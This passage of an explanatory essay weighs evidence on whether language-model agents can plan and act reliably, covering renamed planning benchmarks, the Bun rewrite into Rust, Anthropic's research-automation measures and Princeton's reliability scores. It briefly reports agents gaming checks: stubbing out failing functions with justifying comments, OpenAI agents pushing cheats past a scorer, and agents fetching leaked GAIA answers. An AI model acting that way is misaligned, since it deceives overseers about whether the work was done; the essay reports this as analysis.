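| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
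| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | No | 45 | 44 | 30 |

It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain its success. However, the numbers are small, and each task had only one attempt. The score on Transport rose by four tasks without its names, which gives some idea of how much the scores can vary by chance.

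Kambhampati would also object to using the reasoning text as evidence. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), by his group, argues that the evidence linking such text to the model's internal computation is only circumstantial. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), his lab replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model performed no worse on a formal task. So a model might exploit a puzzle's familiar structure without mentioning it in the text. This weakens the comparison between the two groups, but it doesn't affect the 231 valid plans, which VAL checked without using the reasoning text.

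GPT-5's results fit the recall view better. In the four domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 fell from 73 to 43, and in the other four from 132 to 109. This may be because GPT-5 relied more on what it had learned about these puzzles under their usual names. Corrêa and colleagues examined only Gemini's reasoning, so it isn't known which domains GPT-5 recognised.

#### How much search the problems need

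Some of these domains have a simple recipe that always works. In Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often does this. The recipe never leads to a dead end, so the model doesn't have to search, but it must still track many blocks without a mistake.

This case is hard to classify because the recipe itself may come from textbooks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro can put the recipe's steps together correctly for a new arrangement of blocks, at least when the steps don't interfere with one another much. By Kambhampati's own distinction, the recipe is only planning knowledge, and language models should be unable to combine its steps this way.

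Mistakes are harder to undo in Sokoban, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) found that reasoning models got steadily worse on deliberately simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution needed more than 25 moves. Giving the models planning tools improved their results only modestly.

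Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead in the overall total comes from Childsnack and Spanner, two domains whose plans repeat the same few actions. Without them, Gemini solved 156 tasks with ordinary names and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. The models also need far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds. Renaming made Gemini write much more reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some tasks because it reached that limit.

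### Finding a route and knowing that there is none

A solver can prove that a goal is reachable by finding one valid plan, but to prove that it is unreachable, the solver has to rule out every possible plan. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their experiment doesn't show whether Gemini or GPT-5 can recognise an impossible task, which o1-preview usually could not.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Monash University, suggests that these are separate abilities. It tested open models on 1,040 questions from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel and colleagues, 2026). Some questions are about individual actions, such as which facts will be true after a particular action. Others are about everything that could happen, such as whether any sequence of actions could make a certain fact true.

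The researchers fitted a statistical model from educational testing. In the version that best balanced fit and simplicity, the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) · σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one and a 10% chance on the other answers correctly 9% of the time.

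The first ability corresponded to reasoning about single actions, and it improved when the language models were larger and when they reasoned at length. The second corresponded to reasoning about what is reachable, and it barely changed. For seven of the eight models with a working set-up, an agent harness with files for recording visited states and dead ends did no better overall than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

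Huang and colleagues then gave one model, Qwen3.5 27B, a complete and correct list of the reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about whether a state could be reached rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem incorrectly or failed to list the states properly. This supports the idea that the model can use such a list much better than it can make one. But on questions about facts that every successful plan must pass through, the complete list made no real difference (53.8% without it and 52.3% with it).

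These findings don't contradict those of Corrêa and colleagues, because the two groups asked different questions and tested different models. The largest model in the Monash study had 27 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test the leading commercial models. They accept that larger systems or other training methods might produce the missing ability. In the models they tested, though, getting better at single steps did not bring a better grasp of the whole problem.

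An agent needs to be able to find a plan when one exists and to recognise when none does. If a strike closes the Channel Tunnel and the airports, the right answer may be that the traveller can't reach Paris by three o'clock. An agent that can't establish this may keep trying, or book something useless.

### Does trying actions one at a time help?

Agents usually don't have to write a complete plan in advance, and they might plan better when they can act and see what happens. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 102 Blocksworld problems from past competitions.

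In one condition, the model wrote a whole plan. If a validator rejected it, the model started again with no information about the error. In the other, it took one action at a time in a simulator, saw each resulting state and could return to the start. Every method had three minutes per problem. The model solved 66.7% of the problems when it acted one step at a time and 63.7% when it wrote whole plans. Fast Downward solved 85.3%.

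The two conditions differed by only three problems, and each had one run, so feedback may have made no difference. The model also used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution with feedback. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the feedback was uninformative. The simulator confirmed that an action was allowed but not whether it brought the goal closer, whereas a failing software test shows a coding agent that something specific is wrong. With feedback, the model gave up on six problems as unsolvable, including four it had solved when writing whole plans.

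Göbel and colleagues think the model may have been recalling solutions. Its plans were mostly shorter than those of a version of Fast Downward designed to keep shortening its plans, and step-by-step feedback did not shorten them further. The model usually either produced a near-optimal plan or failed completely, whereas Göbel and colleagues would expect a reasoner to produce more valid but clumsy plans.

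This is suggestive, but a sensible procedure would also produce short plans. A solver that moves only the misplaced blocks, first to the table and then to their final positions, makes at most twice as many moves as necessary. The study also used published problems without renaming anything, so it can't separate recall from computation as well as Corrêa and colleagues' experiment can. Göbel and colleagues acknowledge that testing their explanation would require domains that vary in familiarity.

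The condition without step feedback is a stripped-down form of LLM-Modulo. On the problems it solved, the model typically needed two attempts. On those it failed, it made a median of 15 attempts, and the validator rejected them all. The validator kept bad plans from reaching the user, but it couldn't produce a good plan when the model failed to propose one.

### Looking for planning inside a model

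In all these experiments, researchers infer how a model works from its answers. They can also examine its internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". The researchers found that before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line.

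They then suppressed the activity for "rabbit", and the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The planned word therefore affected the words before it. This refutes the common argument that a program which outputs one word at a time can't plan further ahead.

The rhyming result is much weaker evidence of the kind of planning agents need. To end a line well, the model needs a suitable rhyme and a sentence that leads to it, and it could recall both from the poetry it has read. No word in the line makes another word impossible, whereas pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban makes some later moves impossible. The researchers did not find the model predicting the results of several possible actions and comparing them. Similar evidence from a large model solving Sokoban with random names would bear on Kambhampati's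 claim far more directly.

### What remains of the recall view

The best language models can now produce executable plans for new problems by themselves, so Kambhampati's original claim that language models can't do this no longer holds for them. The strongest model does almost as well without meaningful names. Meaningful names still help, though, and they help some models a lot.

The later claim, that training compiles reasoning into retrieval, remains open. Planning problems are convenient for reinforcement learning because their solutions can be checked automatically, and outsiders don't know how many of them developers used in training. Researchers could test the claim better by inventing new kinds of problem after a model's training had ended, making them steadily larger, and including some with no solution. If performance collapsed as soon as the structure became unfamiliar, the claim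 would look right even for models that pass the renaming test.

The advice to check plans with something other than the model applies whether models recall plans or make them. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, and its plans for the rest come with no guarantee of being correct. Corrêa and colleagues, who reject Kambhampati's diagnosis, also used a validator to discard bad plans, and they see promise in combining language models with classical planners. According to Kambhampati and colleagues' 2025 article, LLM-Modulo works better with a better model, since o1 proposed correct plans more often than earlier models did.

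### When nobody supplies the rules

A PDDL file describes the starting state completely and specifies exactly what every action does. Most agents have neither. In PDDL, buying a ticket might require the traveller to have £90 and leave them with a ticket and £90 less. On a real website, the payment page may freeze after the bank has set the money aside but before the railway has issued a ticket, and a model that can solve any PDDL problem could still press "pay" again.

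A verifier can also fail if it starts with wrong information about the current state. GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder because it had misread a silent error. Its later commands would have been correct in the intended folder, so a verifier given the same wrong starting folder could have approved them all. LLM-Modulo guarantees only that a plan works in the world as the verifier's rules describe it.

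Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models draft these rules and human experts correct them, once for each domain. This could work well for a warehouse or a factory, where the possible actions change slowly, but it is much less practical for an agent that visits websites nobody has described in advance. The Monash experiment is also discouraging, because Qwen3.5 27B often wrote faulty programs even though the questions stated the rules.

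Kambhampati and colleagues say that many reported successes at planning come from settings where an agent can undo its mistakes, and that people confuse "acting" with "planning" when they see a model call a tool. Where a mistake is permanent, much of what the agent knows about an action's likely effect can only come from training.

Outside formal puzzles, then, a planner needs some recall. Renaming the actions is a fair test in Blocksworld because the domain file still states what each action does. On a payment page, the labels provide most of the information a planner has, so even a perfect planner wouldn't know what to do if someone replaced every label with a random string.

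## The view that large-scale training produces general agents

Those who expect large-scale training to produce general agents think today's agents fail because they have practised too few kinds of task, and that enough practice will make them general without a new architecture. If an agent has to know from training how payment pages behave, their remedy is roughly to train it on many more payment pages. They can accept that agents recombine what they have learned, since people do too. For example, a traveller who has never been to Orly can still find the right gate because airports are alike.

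### The case for more practice

The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025 by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a model that imitates people can become competent but probably can't go far beyond them, and that human text good enough to improve strong models is running out. They say an agent can instead produce new data by acting and seeing the results, and that the data improve as the agent does. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step.

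The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the idea to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson". He argued that the biggest advances had come from systems that learn with a lot of computation and little built-in human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton wrote that the language models of the time answered requests without any ability to measure or optimise the future consequences of their actions, which is close to LeCun's complaint. They also suggested that agents could learn world models and plan with them. But they thought "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" was already a good enough foundation. They pointed out that a language model can write intermediate results into its own context and read them back, so in principle it can carry out any algorithm. This counters the claim that the architecture rules out planning, but it doesn't show that training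 will find the right algorithm.

AI companies rely more on the trend of improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Models have made similar progress on planning problems with the names removed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because it has not seen the trend flatten so far.

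Sceptics who predicted that language models would never pass a particular test have usually been wrong. But most of the tests that models have since passed have answers that a program can check, which also makes them easy to train on. These passes are therefore better evidence of ability on checkable tasks than on agents' work in general.

### Why practice in one place might help in another

Suppose developers train a model in *M* environments, and let *J*ₘ(θ) be its average reward in environment *m* with parameters θ. Training raises the average over all of them:

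*J*(θ) = (1/*M*) · Σₘ *J*ₘ(θ)

With 1,000 training environments, memorising the fix for one broken project might raise an agent's success rate in that environment by 50 percentage points, which adds only 0.05 points to its average. Learning to rerun the tests after every edit might add just one point in each environment, but that raises the average by one point. Training on varied environments therefore favours habits that help almost everywhere, such as checking a result, going back after a wrong turn, and reading an error message before trying again. A large model can still memorise the individual fixes.

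The model also practises recovery, which imitation seldom teaches, because it learns from runs that contain its own mistakes.

This approach depends on a reward that tracks success. An automatic check can score millions of attempts, and it doesn't limit the agent to ideas that a human judge already likes. Silver and Sutton give the example of a cake recipe. An expert can judge the recipe by reading it, or someone can bake the cake and judge it by eating it. They call the eater's judgment a grounded reward because it measures the effect of the action.

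Habits probably carry over more easily than facts. A booking agent that has learned to reread the page after submitting a form may detect a frozen payment on a website it has never seen, but rereading the page won't show whether the bank has already set the money aside.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence about which habits matter. It applied the same reinforcement learning to two small models, Qwen and Llama, on a number puzzle, and Qwen improved much more. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked fairly often, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. So the gains depended on the habits, but reinforcement learning mostly strengthened habits that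 a model already had.

### Experiments on transfer

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same model. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to give them as left and right. In a card game, it learned to reach 24 with four cards when jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and then played with these cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

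| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game (games solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |

Chu and colleagues found that more imitation training on one set of rules made the model much worse under the other, while reinforcement learning helped a little. However, the new tasks closely resembled the old ones, and the model still scored only 15% at the card game after reinforcement learning. It also needed some imitation training first, or it could not produce answers in a usable format.

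*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) tested for transfer between less similar tasks. The researchers had a small Qwen model play a simplified form of poker against itself, and its results on mathematics tests improved. They attributed this to general habits, such as working through cases one at a time. Transfer of this kind would support the view, but the model had already been trained on mathematics, so the poker may have brought out a skill it already had.

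Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts per problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts.

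If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mainly made rare successes common.

Critics take this to mean that training adds no new ability. Even if so, that weakens the view less than it seems to, because training can still make a useless agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries into a useful one that succeeds nearly every time. Yue and colleagues worked with fairly small open models, and longer training on more varied tasks might do more. None of these experiments shows how far a leading commercial agent's skills carry over to new tasks, since only its developer knows what it was trained on.

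### The port of Bun

Supporters can also point to long pieces of real work. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner supervised the agents alone and finished in 11 days. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

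Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map to the other, and had it write a guide to the mapping. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults in the change, and another applied the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

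None of the code worked at first. Fixing one structural problem exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through before fixing the test failures. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could run unchanged on the new version. The new version passed all the tests on every platform, with none skipped or deleted, before Sumner merged it. At list prices, the computing would have cost around $165,000.

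Outsiders have confirmed some of the result. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer, so that copy was already using the new Bun. The cloud company Prisma ran a script that made the old version leak memory until its container shut down, but memory use stayed flat on the new version.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, questions how tests that missed so many bugs in the old code can show that a million unreviewed lines of new code work (*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, 2026). "Unreviewed" is a little unfair, since two copies of Claude examined each change and Sumner read a lot of the code himself. But Kelley is right that passing tests are little evidence about behaviour the tests don't cover. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all since fixed.

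Most of the errors came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the old Zig program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that statement in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users get, so the file was never added. Both an agent that matches familiar patterns and a tired engineer would make this mistake.

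Despite his scorn, Kelley admits that he didn't think the technology could do the job, and that Sumner did it. The port is evidence against the idea that agents inevitably fail on long jobs. But it was also close to an ideal job for them, because the old program defined almost everything the new one should do, the tests caught most mistakes quickly, and nothing reached users until Sumner released it. Anthropic reports more cases of the same kind, in which its developers used similar methods to move ten smaller code packages in a month.

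### How much of its research Anthropic hands to Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own models carry out. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, or "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached that level for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in anything the company measured.

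Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might rate other models' work generously, or mistake a confident message for evidence that a job was finished. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says there is no standard method. If the raters' bias stayed the same from February to August, the rise would still be informative, though the level might be wrong.

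In November, an outside assessment by METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore see little of the basis for METR's conclusion. A company can also double its pace with agents that need constant correction, provided its staff catch the errors quickly enough. According to The Decoder, human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

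### Work that is hard to score

Many of the tasks people want agents to do have no equivalent of Bun's tests. No program can check whether an agent gave good career advice, and having a person rate the advice as soon as it is given relies on the human judgement that Silver and Sutton want to move away from.

Silver and Sutton answer that the world provides many grounded signals. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and a health assistant from resting heart rate and sleep. A second network would combine these signals to suit the user's goal and change how it combined them when the user was unhappy.

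These signals arrive late and change for many reasons. If a user's heart rate falls after three months, the assistant's advice may have helped, or the user may have changed jobs. Basic reinforcement learning gives every action in those three months the same credit. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared learning from one final reward to sucking supervision through a straw. Silver and Sutton want to revive value functions, which estimate future reward from the present state, so that an action earns credit as soon as the estimate rises. But the estimate still has to be accurate for a three-month project.

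Agents may also learn to pass a check without doing the job. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify them. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by similar trial and error, but they concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". The correction worked on Bun because the agents' comments revealed the workarounds to an expert who was reading the output. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, spent days trying to get their cheats past the scorer.

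Another worry is that developers train agents on environments that resemble the tests. A rising score would then reflect preparation more than generality. Outsiders can't measure the resemblance because companies don't publish full lists of their training environments. Real work like the Bun port partly answers this worry, since no benchmark contained that job. But fixing broken code until it passes a set of tests is also what agents practice most in training.

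### Learning on the job

A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed while customers use it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel gave this as his main reason for expecting slower progress. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a student who tries once and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher then writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has also never played. Patel thought no notes would be good enough to teach someone this way. He argued that people are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures.

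Karpathy made the same complaint in the October 2025 interview. He said you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember, and he thought fixing this and the other gaps would take about a decade.

Silver and Sutton largely agree with Patel about the facts. They wrote that little or no information typically carries over from one session to the next, and they want agents that learn from a single stream of experience lasting years. They disagree with Patel about how hard such agents will be to build.

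AI companies reply more modestly that memory files and long contexts provide some of this learning. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within the context as learning. The Bun agents shared a written guide, and a new rule in their instructions changed their behaviour within hours. But Sumner supplied that rule. He watched the runs, worked out what was going wrong and had Claude edit the process, so he played the same role as the teacher in Patel's story. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with no skills.

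Patel made a sharper version of this argument in December 2025. AI companies were spending heavily to teach models particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job as people do, this effort was wasted, and if they would not, general agents were not close. The companies could reasonably answer that people go to school before they start work, and that practicing many skills may be how a model learns to learn. That answer is fair only if each new skill takes less training than the last.

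### What the view concedes and predicts

Few people who hold this view claim that agents are dependable now. Silver and Sutton warn that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in and so require "a high bar of trust". At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action by the company's internal research and engineering agents before the action takes effect. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. With more than a billion decisions that month, this amounts to over 20,000 blocked decisions, though some were probably false alarms.

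The view predicts that these failures will become rarer as training grows, even in environments the agent never trained in. Developers could test this by training copies of one model in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total amount of practice, and then evaluating each copy in environments built afterwards. Success in the new environments should keep rising with the number of training environments. If success rises only in the training environments, developers will have to build a new one for every kind of job, and agents will keep failing in rare situations, as LeCun says they do.

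## The view that reliability must be measured and engineered separately from capability

More training can raise an agent's average success rate without making its failures easier to predict. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the average leaves out most of what matters in use, so developers have to measure reliability separately and design for it, whatever happens inside the model. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability and even a good definition of it.

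### Two agents that both score 80%

An erratic agent with an 80% chance of passing each task in a benchmark gets the same average score as a steady agent that always passes the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the others.

Now run every task eight times. The erratic agent passes a given task all eight times with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. The steady agent passes four-fifths of the tasks all eight times and never passes the rest, so its average is 80%. Researchers call this measure pass^*k*. If *p*ₜ is the agent's chance of passing task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, then

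pass^*k* = (1/*T*) · Σₜ *p*ₜᵏ

A more common measure, pass@*k*, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It reverses the ranking of the two agents, giving the erratic one over 99.99% and the steady one 80%. This measure suits a user who can pick out the successful attempt. An airline whose agent answers the same question for eight customers needs all eight answers to be right, so pass^*k* is the better guide there.

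The average success rate, *p̄*, only limits pass^*k* to a range from *p̄*ᵏ to *p̄*. For eight runs, that range is 17% to 80% when the average is 80%, but it narrows to 92% to 99% when the average is 99%. Supporters of large-scale training can therefore argue that agents will become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. A 99% success rate also doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are, which could range from misspelt names to deleted databases.

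### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues turned the four dimensions they borrowed from safety-critical industries (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) into twelve scores between 0 and 1.

Outcome consistency, one of the consistency scores, is (2*p̂* − 1)² for each task, where *p̂* is the share of runs that passed. It is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. The group corrected the formula in an earlier draft, which gave 0 to every task with any disagreement between runs. Other scores compare the types of action the agent takes, their order, and how much time and money each run uses.

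To measure robustness, the researchers make tools fail, alter the format of the data, or reword the request. They then divide the agent's success rate under these conditions by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1.

Predictability depends on the confidence an agent states after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states more confidence for its successes than for its failures. The erratic agent and the steady agent could both state 80% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those statements to find the failures. The Brier score, which covers both qualities, is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

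Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this could do:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still get a high average.

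For agents that act on outside systems or keep memories, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability (roughly, whether the agent can recover from a failure) and governability (roughly, whether people can keep it under control). Rabanser and colleagues also leave out deliberate attacks. In reply to an official request for information about agent security, the Princeton group stressed that agents are unreliable even when nobody attacks them. An agent can also score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing a goal its user doesn't share.

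### What the Princeton study did

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, with one harness for each. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and a program compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

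In the paper, agents attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random word sampling, so any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load. They used GPT-4o to reword each request in five ways, adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. They used other software to make tools fail and to change formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They also used GPT-4o to check the agents' trajectories for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or accessing an account without an identity check.

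The researchers found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. A file in a folder the agent could open contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were available online. Many agents went directly to an online copy. The final results come from a harness that blocks these routes.

### What it found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models have become far more capable over two years but "only slightly more reliable". The 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* have average success rates from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent with the highest success rate ranks third for reliability.

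Reliability has also improved unevenly across benchmarks, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's reliability as 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the agent's actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different search.

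Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. These models are better at estimating how often they will succeed than at telling which tasks they have failed.

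Rewording requests made some models perform considerably worse, mostly on GAIA, while tool failures did little harm to most models. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the design of the fault test may explain it. According to their published pseudocode, the software disrupts 20% of tool calls and then retries each of them up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore receives an error on only 2.1% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). High scores on this test are weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools, and Zhao and colleagues saw agents misread quite simple error messages.

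### How far reliability lags

An agent can fail at nearly everything and still get a respectable reliability score, so a success rate of 80% is hard to compare with a reliability of 0.85. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 20.5% for that model but an outcome consistency of 0.76, because the model failed most tasks every time. Its robustness was 0.98 because it had few successes to lose.

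A fairer comparison is how far each score falls short of perfection. The failure rate drops from 83.3% for the least accurate agent on the tracker to 20.0% for the most accurate, a fall of about three-quarters. The shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.15, or by about half. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

Agents have become much better at succeeding repeatedly on the same task, at least on τ-bench. The published τ-bench scores fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% is 62 out of 78 runs, which is consistent with three runs on each of 26 tasks. With three runs per task, the outcome consistency scores show how many tasks had mixed results, which limits how many the agent can have passed every time. The table applies this arithmetic to Claude 3 Haiku and to the scores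 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Released | Runs passed (of 78) | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | Tasks passed every time (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 47 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

The number of tasks with mixed results barely fell, which is the lag that Rabanser and colleagues describe. But the number the agent passed every time rose from at most 3 to at least 18, which would matter more to an airline. Three runs of 26 tasks is a small sample, and an agent that passes a task three times may fail on the fourth try.

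Results on GAIA support the claim better. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the most consistent agent scores 0.72 for consistency but succeeds only 34.7% of the time. Two agents that succeed more than 70% of the time have lower consistency scores, 0.67 and 0.63.

The Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability, and it tends to rise when an agent succeeds more often, even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its own limits. An agent that claimed 90% confidence after every task would score 0.35 with Claude 3 Haiku's success rate on τ-bench, 0.67 with GPT-5.2's and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores were 0.38, 0.69 and 0.84. So most of the apparent gain in predictability could be a gain in capability. The predictability gain accounts for more than 60% of GPT-5.5's improvement in overall reliability over GPT-5.2 on τ-bench.

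Leaving out safety has the opposite effect, because agents have become much safer. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. If safety counted as much as the other three dimensions, the rise in overall reliability between these two models would be 0.24 instead of 0.18. However, the average severity of the violations fell only from 0.7 to 0.6, which is still worse than medium.

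A different harness might also have given different results. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% in Claude Code, according to Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5*. It scored 42.22% in the CORE-Agent harness and 33.33% in HAL Generalist Agent, according to Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The reliability study used HAL Generalist Agent for GAIA. These success rates don't show how the harness affects reliability, but they differ enough that it is risky to treat the GAIA scores as a property of the models. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to test Claude Code and Codex. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also warns that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks, the software that runs them and the judge.

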